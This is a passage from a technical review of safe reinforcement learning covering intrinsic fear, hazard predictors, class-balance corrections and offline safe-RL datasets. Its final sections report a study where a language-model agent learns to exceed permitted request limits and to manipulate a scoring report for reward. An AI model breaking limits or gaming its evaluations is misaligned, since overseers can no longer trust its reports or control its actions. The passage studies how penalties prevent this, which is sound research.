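A planner also has to check how the code handles the end of an episode, because the published pseudocode assigns the full penalty to every state that ends one. This works if every episode ends in catastrophe, but a robot that reached the far end of the walkway would get the same penalty as one that fell.

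### What the penalty can cost

Penalising danger could steer the agent away from the best policy, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this loses. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. Its average penalty is then at most λε per step. The policy that scores highest with the penalty included must score at least as well as this one, and removing the penalty cannot lower its score. Its average reward is therefore within λε of the best possible.

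With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, it could be as high as 0.4, which is a lot when the reward can't exceed 1. The bound is also weak if the fastest route runs along the edge of the walkway, because ε is then large and the robot may learn a slower route.

A second theorem covers an imperfect fear model. The loss from the model's errors shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training samples, but the proof has a constant of 3,200. Even for a model with a VC dimension of 100, far below that of most neural networks, the bound on the error rate stays above 100% until about 330,000 samples. The walkway robot's whole run has 100,000 steps. The proof also assumes the samples come from the agent's own visits, but the algorithm draws half of them from the danger buffer.

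### What intrinsic fear achieved

The experiments covered the two toy problems and three Atari games, in which every lost life counted as a catastrophe.

| Task | Fear radius | Result compared with an ordinary DQN |
|---|---|---|
| *Adventure Seeker* | 5 | Much better; stopped falling altogether within 14 runs |
| Cart and pole | 20 | Much better |
| *Seaquest* | 5 | Higher reward, similar rate of lost lives |
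| *Asteroids* | 5 | Higher reward, fewer lost lives |
| *Freeway* | 5 | Learned quickly, while the DQN never scored |

The toy problems are the best evidence that the method prevents forgetting. In *Freeway*, the DQN never learned anything it could forget, so the gain must come from the penalty's extra guidance. In *Seaquest*, the agent may have given up lives to score points.

The fear radius made a big difference. With a radius of 5 on the cart and pole, some agents survived for millions of steps and others failed many times. In the bad runs, the fear model warned only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the good runs, it often output values between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that these gave the DQN more information about which way to go.

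They also tried the simpler fix of drawing catastrophic states more often when training the DQN itself. This did no better than an ordinary DQN, and they concluded that the agent seems to need the notion of a danger zone. One plausible explanation is that a record of a fall provides direct information only about the last step. Earlier states get that information through a chain of value estimates, which later batches can overwrite, whereas the fear model has a direct label for each of the last k states. They report the finding in one sentence, without figures or a sampling rate, so a different rate might have worked.

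### A two-buffer critic from 2026

Separate buffers for safe and unsafe states are still in use. Ju and colleagues use them to train the safety critic for a simulated four-legged robot, with batches that are 20% safe and 80% unsafe. The critic estimates the chance that the robot will stay up for the next H steps. An unsafe record from n steps before a fall gets a weight of 0.95ⁿ, because a fall further away is weaker evidence about the current state. The weight is 0.77 at 5 steps and 0.28 at 25 steps.

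Two other training terms keep the score consistent between consecutive steps and prevent it from changing abruptly between similar states. The method trains five critics from different random starting points and averages the most pessimistic 40% of their estimates.

Ju and colleagues compared their critic with SafeFall, a 2025 method for predicting falls, under random pushes.

| | New critic, flat ground | SafeFall, flat ground | New critic, uneven ground | SafeFall, uneven ground |
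|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes rated safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes rated unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Steps of warning before a failure | 30.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 54.8% |

On flat ground, the new critic gave about 0.6 seconds of warning (30 steps at the simulation's 50 steps per second), compared with 0.24 seconds (12 steps) for SafeFall. It missed fewer failures but raised over four times as many false alarms.

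The accuracy figures don't fit the rest of the table. If the critic is wrong about 8.0% of unsafe episodes and 7.4% of safe ones, its accuracy must be about 92%. Even if both figures were shares of all episodes, accuracy would be about 85%. At least one of these rows must be mislabeled, so it is safer to rely on the warning times.

The experiments also varied the horizon H, and 25 steps gave the best compromise. A horizon of 1 was short-sighted, and 50 made the critic too cautious. The list of settings gives H = 5, so it isn't clear which value the main results used. Ju and colleagues never tried a single buffer or a different ratio, so the results don't show how much the separate buffers contributed, or whether 80% is better than 50%. They write that replaying unsafe samples helps to maintain calibration, which means that about 10% of the states with a predicted risk of 10% lead to a fall.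 They didn't measure calibration, and there is good reason to expect that replaying unsafe samples makes it worse.

### What half-and-half batches do to probabilities

A network trained on batches with equal numbers of safe and dangerous states learns to predict danger as if half of all states were dangerous. Suppose the robot leans sharply to the left in 9% of dangerous states and 1% of safe ones. In these batches, 90% of the states with this lean are dangerous, so the network learns to output 0.9.

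In 10,000 real states, of which 1% are danger states, the lean appears in 9 of the 100 danger states and 99 of the 9,900 safe ones. The true probability that a state with the lean is a danger state is therefore 9/108, or about 8.3%.

The general correction uses odds, which are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety:

real odds = output odds × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [q/(1 − q)]

Here π is the share of danger states in real data and q is their share in the training batches. When half the states in each batch are dangerous, the last factor is 1. If π = 0.01, an output of 0.9 has odds of 9, and the corrected odds are 9 × 0.01/0.99 = 0.091, which is a probability of 8.3%.

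| Danger states in real data | Real chance if the output is 0.9 | Real chance if the output is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.025% |

Suppose the planner wants to block any action that leads to a state with more than a 20% chance of danger, so it blocks actions when the predictor's output exceeds 0.2. When danger states are 1% of the data, the filter starts blocking at a real risk of 0.25%, which is 80 times stricter than intended. If the robot improves and their share of the data drops to 0.1%, the filter becomes 800 times too strict with the same threshold. The correct threshold would be 0.961 in the first case and 0.996 in the second.

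Suppose that at a threshold of 0.2 the predictor flags 95% of danger states and 15% of safe ones. In 10,000 states with 100 danger states, it raises 95 correct alarms and 1,485 false ones. At a threshold of 0.961, it might flag 60% of danger states and 0.5% of safe ones, for 60 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. The higher threshold misses more danger states, so a planner may use a lower one, but should do so deliberately.

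Batches with 80% unsafe records distort the output further. If the real share of unsafe records is 1%, an output of 0.9 corresponds to a risk of about 2.2%. The formula wouldn't fully correct Ju and colleagues' critic, because the 0.95ⁿ weights, the extra training terms and the pessimistic averaging also affect its output.

### Applying the correction

The correction takes one line of code. Most classifiers compute a raw score and then squash it into the range 0 to 1. If the training batches are half safe and half unsafe, but only 1% of real states are unsafe, the planner subtracts the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, from the raw score.

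Estimating the real share is harder. If the latest 10,000 steps contain two falls, the estimate is 0.1%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.36%. An output of 0.9 could then mean a risk of 0.1% or 3%. A longer stretch of data gives a steadier estimate but includes steps from older, clumsier policies.

The formula also assumes that the danger states in the buffer resemble the ones the robot meets now. If most of the stored danger states show early falls from the middle of the walkway, but the robot now falls only at a gap, no single constant will correct the scores.

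Correcting the predictor's outputs for the real share of unsafe states never changes which of two states has the higher score, so a planner that only ranks states can skip it. The correction could even weaken a penalty like the one in intrinsic fear. If 1% of states are really unsafe, outputs of 0.1 and 0.5 become about 0.001 and 0.01, and the graded warnings that seemed to help on the cart-pole task would almost disappear unless the planner also raised λ.

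### Oversampling, loss weights and priorities

The main risk of oversampling, or drawing danger states more often than they occur, is that the network may memorise individual falls instead of learning what they have in common. At a 0.02% chance of falling per step, 100,000 steps contain about 20 falls and 100 danger states. If danger states make up half of each batch of 256, each batch draws 128 times from those 100 states. After 100,000 updates, the network has trained on each danger state about 128,000 times and on each safe state about 128 times. A smaller share, such as 10%, reduces the repetition while still putting about 26 danger states in every batch.

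*Loss weighting* draws batches uniformly but multiplies the error on each danger state. If danger states make up 0.1% of the data, a weight of 999 gives them the same total influence as safe states. On average this has the same effect as half-and-half batches, and the outputs need the same correction. But the updates are much more erratic, because about 77% of batches contain no danger state, and about 20% contain exactly one, which outweighs the other 255 records combined. Weighting works better when danger states are common enough to appear in nearly every batch.

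*Prioritised replay* draws a record more often if the network's last error on it was large. It needs no separate buffers and spends less time on danger states that the network already predicts well. But a fall caused by an unpredictable gust produces a large error every time, so the algorithm may keep drawing it without learning anything. The usual version also updates a record's priority only when it draws that record. If the network learns to predict a fall and then forgets it, the record keeps its low priority, so this method protects less well against forgetting than a fixed quota.

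When each record has its own chance of being in a batch, the effect on predicted probabilities is harder to undo with a single constant. The standard remedy is to divide each record's error by that chance, which, when applied in full, restores the real proportions of safe and unsafe states on average.

For the walkway robot, a fixed quota from a danger buffer looks like the best default, because it guarantees dangerous examples in every batch and the oversampling is simple to correct for. This judgement is based on the arithmetic, since neither Lipton and colleagues nor Ju and colleagues compared the three methods on a hazard predictor.

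### Labelling near misses

Suppose the robot leans 15 degrees ten times, recovering from seven leans and falling after three. If the planner labels each lean by what happened next, the predictor learns that such a lean carries a 30% risk of falling, provided the safe and unsafe examples have not been rebalanced. Labeling all ten as dangerous because of how they looked would only teach the predictor to detect leaning, which the tilt sensor already does. The recoveries are therefore valuable as safe examples, even though they look like labeling mistakes.

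Labelling states by outcome requires choosing how many steps before a fall to label unsafe. A radius of 20 steps gives four times as many unsafe states per fall as a radius of 5, which reduces the imbalance between safe and unsafe states, but more of the states labelled unsafe were still harmless at the time. Ju and colleagues compromise by labelling the earlier states unsafe but giving them less weight.

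SafeFall labels the first two-thirds of a run as safe, the last 100 milliseconds as unsafe, and the steps in between as ambiguous. In a ten-second run, only five of the 500 steps are unsafe examples. Ju and colleagues found that SafeFall's predictions tended to change sharply just before a fall. They also point out that labels tied to a single final event can't properly represent a run with a stumble, a recovery and then a fall.

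Time limits can corrupt these labels, just as they can corrupt value targets. With a horizon of 25 steps, the planner should leave the last 25 states of a truncated episode out of both buffers.

### Asking a person about imagined hazards

Better sampling can't create a hazard that the robot has never recorded. A team can instead generate unsafe examples with a model. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, do this with a method called ReQueST. It starts with a model of how the environment responds to actions, then repeats three steps:

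1. The algorithm searches for an imagined run that would be useful to label.
2. A person labels each step of that run as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. The algorithm trains a reward model on all the labels so far.

Its search maximises usefulness + w × log p, where p is the probability of the run under the model and w sets how realistic the run has to be. Usefulness can be measured in four ways, by how uncertain the reward model is, how high its predicted reward is, how low its predicted reward is, or how much the run differs from the reward model's training data. Searching for runs with low predicted reward adds unsafe states that the robot would rarely reach by itself.

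In a simple navigation task, ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly without the agent visiting any, and the resulting agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned only from real runs never learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time. To produce this contrast, Reddy and colleagues started training in the corner opposite the trap, started testing next to it, and let the algorithm query any position on the map. They also wrote the model of the environment by hand and used simulated people. When testing started in the same place as training, ReQueST performed the same as the alternatives or worse.

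Their car-racing game provides more relevant evidence about class balance. Removing the search for low predicted reward hurt performance more than removing any of the other three searches, because unsafe states were otherwise rare in the data. The main source of error in the game was unrealistic runs, which were difficult to interpret. The method worked best when every imagined run had to follow the model's predicted dynamics.

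In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people and a model that predicts camera images. In one version, the agent must collect apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the simulated platform to provide data for the model. They spent another 10 hours drawing curves that scored video clips generated by the model from −1 to 1, with negative scores near the edge.

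The agent collected two of the three apples on average, and training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Contractors' mistakes caused most of the remaining falls. On a real walkway, much of the risk would therefore come from the people steering the robot instead of from its exploration.

Rahtz and colleagues then removed every run with an unsafe state from the model's training data, collected new feedback and trained again. The agent's safety in testing did not change significantly. A predictor can apparently learn that an edge is dangerous without any example of a fall, if a person recognises the danger. This wouldn't help with a hazard the person can't see, such as a rotten plank that looks like the others.

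### Driving into hazards inside a learned model

Searching for useful runs takes time. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) found that each 50-step clip took over three minutes to compute in their version of the car-racing game, so the 75 clips that ReQueST needed for its best overall result took about four hours. In their own method, DROPJ, a person drives inside the learned model and goes off the road on purpose. Ten episodes of about 30 seconds each provided enough material.

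The person then compares pairs of clips and says whether safety was the reason for each choice. A choice made for safety is labelled 0 or 1, and any other choice is labelled 0.25 or 0.75. If the model rates two clips as equally good, its prediction is 0.5, so the error is 0.5 for a safety comparison and 0.25 for any other. Safety comparisons therefore affect the model twice as much, which makes this a form of loss weighting. With 500 comparisons, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain preferences, but it also tended to earn less reward.

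Kazantzidis and colleagues report no unsafe steps during training, compared with about 50,000 for an ordinary algorithm. Their count of zero excludes the 600 recorded runs they used to build the model, some of which included unsafe driving. They say such data should contain past failures or controlled accidents, such as a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. For the walkway, this would be a set of falls onto a crash mat.

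The car drove reasonably well even with 25 recorded runs instead of 600, when the model could barely reproduce bends. With 10 runs, performance dropped sharply. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both caused a large drop in performance, probably because the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger.

A preference model outputs scores rather than probabilities. Estimating the chance of a fall for a planner still requires fitting those scores to real outcomes, and the correction for balanced batches doesn't apply to them.

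### Choosing the mix in a simulator

A team with a rough model of the robot can label any state by simulation. In *Data Generation Method for Learning a Low-dimensional Safe Region*, Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2021) start the simulated system in a chosen state and switch on a backup controller. They label the state safe if the controller returns the system to a known safe position. This handles near misses well because the label depends on whether the robot can recover, not on what it happened to do.

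To choose which states to simulate, Zhou and colleagues draw a fraction α uniformly from all possible states and the rest from a normal distribution fitted to the states that the simulated system visits under a random policy. Uniform draws include fewer safe states, so a new state is less likely to have a safe example near it, and the predictor tends to rate it as unsafe. A larger α therefore makes the predictor more cautious and limits how much the robot can explore.

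For example, suppose 70% of uniformly drawn poses would end in a fall, compared with 5% of poses from typical walking. With α = 0.5, danger states make up 37.5% of the training data. The odds correction would be only approximate, because a random pose that leads to a fall may be very different from the danger states the robot meets while walking.

Zhou and colleagues also bound the predictor's error on the real system. It is at most the sum of three terms:

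- its error on the simulated data;
- half the distance between the simulated and real distributions of states, by a measure that depends on the type of predictor;
- the share of states where the simulator and the real system disagree about safety.

Better sampling can reduce the first two terms but can't change the last. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, more samples will only make the predictor fit the wrong boundary more closely. The bound also counts missed dangers and false alarms together. When only 1% of real states are dangerous, a predictor with a total error of 1% could miss all of them.

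### Making rare events common and then weighting them back

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues also create rare hazards, but to test a finished driving system. They train the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. To make this learnable, they remove the uneventful states from the training data and connect the critical ones directly, so the network doesn't spend most of its updates on ordinary driving. They report that this makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

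The method records how much more likely it has made each manoeuvre, so it can estimate the real accident rate. If a cut-in happens 1,000 times as often in the test as on real roads, a crash that follows it counts as 0.001 of a crash. Fifty such crashes in 10,000 simulated kilometres would give an estimate of 0.05 crashes over that distance. A hazard predictor could train on such data, weighted the same way, and keep its probabilities correct.

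Errors in the weights cause proportional errors in the result. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the traffic model assumes, the true rate of cut-in crashes is three times the estimate. Removing uneventful states also requires a rule for which states are critical, and any hazard the rule doesn't cover will be missing from the dense data.

### Combining real and simulated records

If a team has few real falls and fills the danger buffer from a simulator and the safe buffer from the real robot, the predictor could learn to distinguish simulated data from real data. For instance, if simulated sensor readings have less noise, the network could rate clean readings as dangerous and noisy ones as safe. It would then do very well on held-out data from the same two buffers but be useless for predicting falls on the walkway.

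Each source should therefore supply both safe and unsafe states, in similar proportions. Every training batch can include the few real falls alongside simulated ones, and real recoveries among the safe examples. Before the planner uses the predictor, developers can test it on simulated states where the robot is walking steadily down the middle. If it rates them as dangerous, it has probably learned to recognise simulated states instead of unsafe ones.

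## Mixing safe and unsafe trajectories when training the policy

A policy and a hazard predictor need different mixes of safe and unsafe data, because a policy that imitates unsafe examples learns to repeat them. Suppose 100 records show a robot at a gap in a walkway. In 50 of them it takes a short step and gets across, and in the other 50 it jumps and falls. A predictor trained on all 100 records learns that jumping is dangerous, but a policy that imitates them all learns to jump half the time.

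Policies usually learn from whole *trajectories*. A trajectory is the record of one episode, with every state, action, reward and cost in order.

### Copying unsafe successes

In *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when imitation includes unsafe behaviour. Their simulated robot arm lifts objects out of containers, as in the board game Operation, and touching a container counts as a violation. They used earlier tasks to train a *behaviour prior*, a model of the actions that make sense in each state. A policy for a new task then learns faster because it chooses mainly among actions that are likely under the prior.

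Slack and colleagues compared two versions of PARROT, an established prior. One learned only from successful, safe trajectories, while the other also learned from successful trajectories with violations. The second version led to more violations per step and lower success rates on new tasks. These results are shown only as curves, without numerical values.

Leaving out unsafe trajectories doesn't make the prior safe, though. The version of PARROT that learned from safe data still gave high probability to many unsafe actions, because it had no examples of them and its guesses there were poor. SAFER uses the unsafe records as examples of what to avoid. Leaving out a term that keeps the model simple, it maximises

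log p(safe action) − λ log p(unsafe action)

where p is the probability under the prior and λ sets how strongly training pushes unsafe actions down. SAFER also summarises the last few camera images in a *safety variable*, which can record things like the position of an obstacle. These are averages over six test tasks, with 50,000 steps of training on each:

| Behaviour prior | Success rate | Violations |
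|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1,609 |
| PARROT, safe data only | 15.8% | 1,757 |
| SAFER without the unsafe examples | 12.7% | 3,080 |
| SAFER | 60.6% | 473 |

The third row has the safety variable but not the second term of the formula, so most of SAFER's advantage comes from the unsafe examples. The averages overstate the difference in safety because PARROT had 6,332 violations in one task. In two of the others, it had only slightly more than SAFER.

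Even a policy that imitates safe data accurately can act unsafely. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) points out that a policy fitted to safe transitions may give some probability to behaviour outside the data. If the walkway robot has a 0.1% chance per step of doing something outside the data, it will do so at least once in about 18% of 200-step episodes.

### Three kinds of fixed dataset

The mix of safe and unsafe trajectories matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more. Offline algorithms usually keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour to limit extrapolation error, which is unsafe if that behaviour was unsafe.

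Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, classify datasets by comparing the policy that collected them with the best policy within the cost limit:

- A *conservative* dataset comes from a policy with lower cost and lower reward than the best safe policy. On the walkway, this would be a robot that shuffles.
- A *tempting* dataset comes from a policy with higher reward than the best safe policy. Such a policy must break the limit, since otherwise it would itself be the best safe policy. This would be a robot that runs.
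- A *hybrid* dataset contains both extremes but has few trajectories with medium reward and medium cost.

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) plots several benchmark datasets and finds that unsafe trajectories, which exceed the cost limit, often outnumber safe ones.

Yao and colleagues bound how far a learned policy's expected cost can be from that of the best safe policy:

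difference ≤ 2C/(1 − γ) × (distance between states + distance between actions)

C is the highest cost of one step. The first distance compares the states in the dataset with those the best safe policy visits, and the second compares the two policies' actions. Both run from 0 to 1. With C = 1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.05 in the states alone allows a difference of 10 in total discounted cost, so the bound is loose. But it shows that a high share of safe trajectories isn't enough, because a dataset of perfectly safe shuffling can be as far from a good crossing as a dataset of running.

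### A mix that meets the limit on average

Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it tilts more than 20 degrees, and the limit is an expected cost of 15 per episode. The dataset contains two kinds of trajectory:

| | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Careful crossing | 60 | 6 |
| Hurried crossing | 100 | 42 |

If a share p of the trajectories are hurried, the average cost is 6(1 − p) + 42p = 6 + 36p. This equals the limit of 15 when p = 0.25, which gives an average reward of 70. A policy that exactly reproduces this mix meets the limit on average, but one episode in four has a cost of 42, nearly three times the limit.

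The policy may break the limit much more often than that, because it chooses an action at each step and may have no memory of whether the robot began the crossing carefully or in a hurry. Suppose the walkway has three equal sections, and the robot hurries through each with a probability of 25%, independently of the others. A careful section costs 2 and a hurried one costs 14. The average cost per episode is still 15, but a single hurried section brings an episode's cost to 18.

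| Hurried sections | Probability | Cost of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 6 |
| 1 | 42% | 18 |
| 2 | 14% | 30 |
| 3 | 2% | 42 |

About 58% of episodes now exceed a cost of 15, compared with only 25% of the recorded ones. A planner that must keep every episode within the limit can't use any hurried sections. The weakness of a hybrid dataset is that the best solution might be a brisk gait with a cost of about 14, which neither kind of trajectory contains.

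### When safe data make a policy reckless

In some experiments, training on safe data alone made a policy *less* safe. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, trained a simulated robot to reach goals and avoid hazards using only camera images. They used 600 trajectories with five ratios of safe to unsafe data, and collected the unsafe trajectories with an agent that ignored safety costs.

Training on purely safe data produced a policy with high reward and high cost, while purely unsafe data led to low reward and low cost. Cao and colleagues' method first learns a model of the environment, then trains the policy largely on runs inside that model. If the data are all safe, the model predicts a cost of 0 everywhere, as in the earlier two-action problem, so the policy goes through the hazards. If the data are all unsafe, the model predicts danger so often that the policy learns not to attempt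 the task.

The policy performed best when trained on a mixture of safe and unsafe trajectories. The standard dataset contained 200 trajectories each from a safe policy, an unsafe one and a random one. In the task used to compare five mixing ratios, the policy trained on this dataset had a reward of 8.1 and a cost of 7.5, compared with 9.5 and 367 for a method that ignored costs. Adding random trajectories to safe ones also reduced the cost. The results for the five ratios appear only as curves for that task, so they don't identify a best ratio for other tasks.

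These findings are consistent with Slack and colleagues' results. PARROT copies the behaviour in its data, so unsafe trajectories make it worse. Cao and colleagues' method also uses unsafe trajectories to learn safety costs, and it can't detect danger without them. For the walkway robot, it makes sense to train the cost estimates on both kinds of trajectory but let the policy imitate only the safe ones.

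More recent work supports including some unsafe examples. *OSIL* (2026) learns from a set of non-preferred trajectories, which show behaviour to avoid. In one simulated task, the researchers gave it 5, 10, 20 or 50 such trajectories. Performance gradually declined as the number fell, because smaller sets covered fewer kinds of bad behaviour. The other methods in the comparison also learned safe behaviour less well with fewer trajectories.

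### If the dataset contains no violations

A team may have no unsafe trajectories because somebody always stepped in. Suppose an operator grabs the robot's harness whenever it leans too far. The trajectory then ends with the robot leaning, and its recorded cost is 0. In fact the robot was at a dead end, because without the operator it would have fallen. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, point out that existing methods treat such states as being as safe as any other. Their method, PROCO, generates the missing violations:

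1. A large language model writes a cost function from a description of the safety rule in ordinary language. Its instructions tell it to be stricter than the rule.
2. The algorithm checks this function against any real unsafe transitions, of which there are at most 100, and requires it to flag all of them. It also checks that the share of safe records flagged as unsafe is within a set range. If either check fails, the language model gets feedback and tries again.
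3. The algorithm trains several models of the environment on the recorded data.
4. It starts imagined runs from recorded states, adds noise to the policy's actions, and keeps only the runs that contain a violation.
5. It trains a danger estimate on the real and imagined data, using the most pessimistic of the environment models for the imagined part. An existing offline algorithm then uses this estimate to train the policy.

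The stricter cost function reduces the effect of errors in the environment models. If the function counts a tilt of 25 degrees as unsafe, the models may have to predict only three steps ahead, instead of the ten it might take to predict the fall.

Xue and colleagues report improvements of over 400% in safety performance on safe-only datasets. A reduction in violations cannot exceed 100%, so this figure is probably based on a ratio of costs. The method requires someone who can describe the hazard. Without real violations, step 2 can check how strict the cost function is but not whether it detects danger.

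### Filtering by outcome

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) keeps the unsafe trajectories in a mixed dataset as negative examples instead of removing them. It splits the trajectories at the cost limit and ranks the safe ones by reward. It then labels the top x% of the safe trajectories desirable, and the bottom y% of the safe trajectories and all the unsafe ones undesirable.

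Suppose 400 of 1,000 trajectories are within the limit, and x and y are both 25. The method then has 100 desirable trajectories and 700 undesirable ones, and leaves out the 200 in the middle. Desirable trajectories get weights between 0.5 and 1, which increase with reward. Every unsafe trajectory gets a weight of 1, regardless of its reward.

Sorting trajectories by outcome can label some as safe when they were only lucky. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which presents the DSRL benchmark, notes that some of its datasets contain trajectories with high reward and low cost because of "lucky" starting positions. An agent that starts in a less favourable position may not be able to repeat them.

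Random events during an episode cause the same problem. If the robot runs across the walkway 1,000 times with a 20% chance of falling each time, about 800 trajectories have no fall and a high reward. A filter keeps only these, but a policy that copies them will still fall in about 20% of episodes. The planner can reduce this error by estimating the risk of each way of crossing from all the trajectories that used it, including those that ended in a fall.

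### Reweighting and conditioning on cost

Reweighting keeps every trajectory but draws some more often. If the dataset has 900 hurried crossings and 100 careful ones, drawing each careful crossing 27 times as often as each hurried one reduces the hurried share of the draws to 25%. The policy might then memorise the few careful crossings, as a predictor can memorise individual falls.

Yao and colleagues tested weights that depend on both reward and cost. These worked when the dataset covered the whole range of behaviour. They failed on a tempting dataset, because weighting cannot add good safe behaviour that is missing from the data.

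The Constrained Decision Transformer, a 2023 method, tells the policy what cost to aim for:

1. It labels each step of a recorded trajectory with the reward and cost still to come in that episode.
2. It trains a network to predict the recorded action from these two labels and the recent history.
3. When the robot acts, the planner supplies a target reward and the cost limit in place of the labels.
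4. After each step, the algorithm subtracts the reward and cost received from the two targets.

In the example above, the network should predict careful steps when given a reward label of 60 and a cost label of 6, and hurried steps when given 100 and 42. The labels distinguish the two kinds of trajectory, so the robot is less likely to switch between them mid-crossing. But if the planner specifies a reward of 100 and a cost of 15, the network has to extrapolate, because no recorded trajectory achieves both.

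### Generating the missing trajectories

Yao and colleagues' own method, OASIS, fills this gap with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data in small steps.

1. The diffusion model trains on short sequences of recorded states, labelled with their total reward and cost. Sometimes the labels are blank, so that it also learns what sequences look like in general.
2. Other networks learn to infer the action that leads from one state to the next, and to predict its reward and cost.
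3. To generate a new sequence, the algorithm takes a recorded state as the start and fills the rest with noise.
4. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step, steering the sequence towards a target reward and a cost that fits the limit.
5. The other networks add the actions, rewards and costs.
6. An ordinary offline algorithm trains on the generated data.

The ordinary algorithm is BCQ-Lag, which keeps the policy close to its data and adjusts a penalty on cost. Yao and colleagues also ran BCQ-Lag on the original data, which shows how much changing the data contributed. Their main experiment used tempting datasets for six simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 20. Each cell below gives the reward as a share of the dataset's highest reward, followed by the cost.

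| Task | Plain imitation | Constrained Decision Transformer | BCQ-Lag, original data | BCQ-Lag, OASIS data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.55 / 41 | 0.35 / 31 | 0.51 / 39 | 0.28 / 16 |
| CarRun | 0.94 / 30 | 0.96 / 13 | 0.96 / 46 | 0.85 / 0.4 |
| DroneRun | 0.62 / 70 | 0.84 / 151 | 0.76 / 104 | 0.13 / 16 |
| BallCircle | 0.73 / 51 | 0.73 / 27 | 0.76 / 52 | 0.70 / 9 |
| CarCircle | 0.59 / 68 | 0.71 / 48 | 0.79 / 65 | 0.76 / 18 |
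| DroneCircle | 0.82 / 66 | 0.17 / 22 | 0.88 / 78 | 0.60 / 5 |

BCQ-Lag broke the cost limit in all six tasks when trained on the original data, but its average cost was within the limit in all of them when trained on the generated data. This reduced reward very little in the Circle tasks for the ball and the car, but in DroneRun the safe policy hardly did the task. The Constrained Decision Transformer broke the limit in five tasks, though it was better than OASIS in CarRun.

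These are averages over three training runs. For CarCircle, the average cost is 0.89 times the limit with a standard deviation of 0.59. Three runs that all stayed within the limit couldn't vary that much, so at least one must have exceeded it. The same is true of DroneRun. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching zero violations remains difficult with imperfect data.

OASIS also needed little data, learning a good policy in BallCircle from a generated dataset less than 2% of the size of the original. A few suitable trajectories can therefore be more useful than many unsuitable ones, if the generator's cost estimates are right.

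### Language-model agents that profit from violations

When a policy collects its own training data, the mix of safe and unsafe trajectories changes as it learns. If unsafe trajectories earn more reward, the agent produces more of them, and they make up a larger share of the data in the next round of training. Shen (2026) studied this in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* with a language-model agent, which carries out tasks by using software tools.

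In one type of task, the agent completes jobs with the help of an external service. The instructions limit how many requests it may make, but the tools let it exceed that limit. By making more requests, the agent can complete more jobs and earn more reward. For every such *conflict task*, Shen checked that the agent could reach the goal within the rules, and that breaking them could earn more reward than any permitted strategy. Each task also had a version with a higher limit, in which the same actions were permitted.

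The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a fairly small model. One copy trained on the task reward alone. Another trained on the same reward, minus 1 whenever a program found a violation anywhere in its trajectory. The table shows the results for 24 tasks with two attempts at each. Work is scored from 0 to 1.

| | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
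| Attempts with a violation that beat every permitted strategy | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done with the smaller allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with the larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The penalty reduced the agent's work by only about 3% under the larger allowance, which gives the fairer comparison. Under the smaller allowance, the penalty lowered the score from 0.908 to 0.689, but much of the extra work done without it came from requests that the agent wasn't allowed to make. Both trained agents did more work than the original model.

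The extra reward doesn't always come from real work. In a software repair task, the score depended on a report that the agent could manipulate. After training on the task reward, the agent's score approached the maximum, while real repair work in the version with looser rules fell from 0.926 to 0.208.

Shen also varied the share of conflict tasks. A smaller share slowed the learning of violations but didn't prevent it. When 25% of training tasks were conflict tasks, agents made profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts at the request task, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training when all were conflict tasks. With longer training, the rate with the 25% share rose to 97.9%.

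### Why the penalty works better early

Shen's training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose six of eight attempts follow the rules and score 0.7, and two break them and score 0.9. The average is 0.75, so training reinforces the rule-breaking attempts. With the penalty, those two attempts score −0.1 and the average falls to 0.5, so training reinforces the rule-following ones.

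If all eight attempts in a group break the rules, the penalty lowers every score and the group average by 1. Each score's difference from the average stays the same, so the agent learns nothing from the penalty. If attempts were independent and 90% of them broke the rules, this would happen in about 43% of groups.

This may partly explain why the penalty worked less well on an agent that had already learned to break the rules. When Shen continued training such an agent with the task reward alone, it broke the rules in 43, 44 and 46 of 48 attempts on three sets of tasks. With the penalty added, the agent broke them in 31, 34 and 35. A planner should therefore apply the penalty from the start, or add some permitted trajectories to the training data so that the agent has better examples for comparison.

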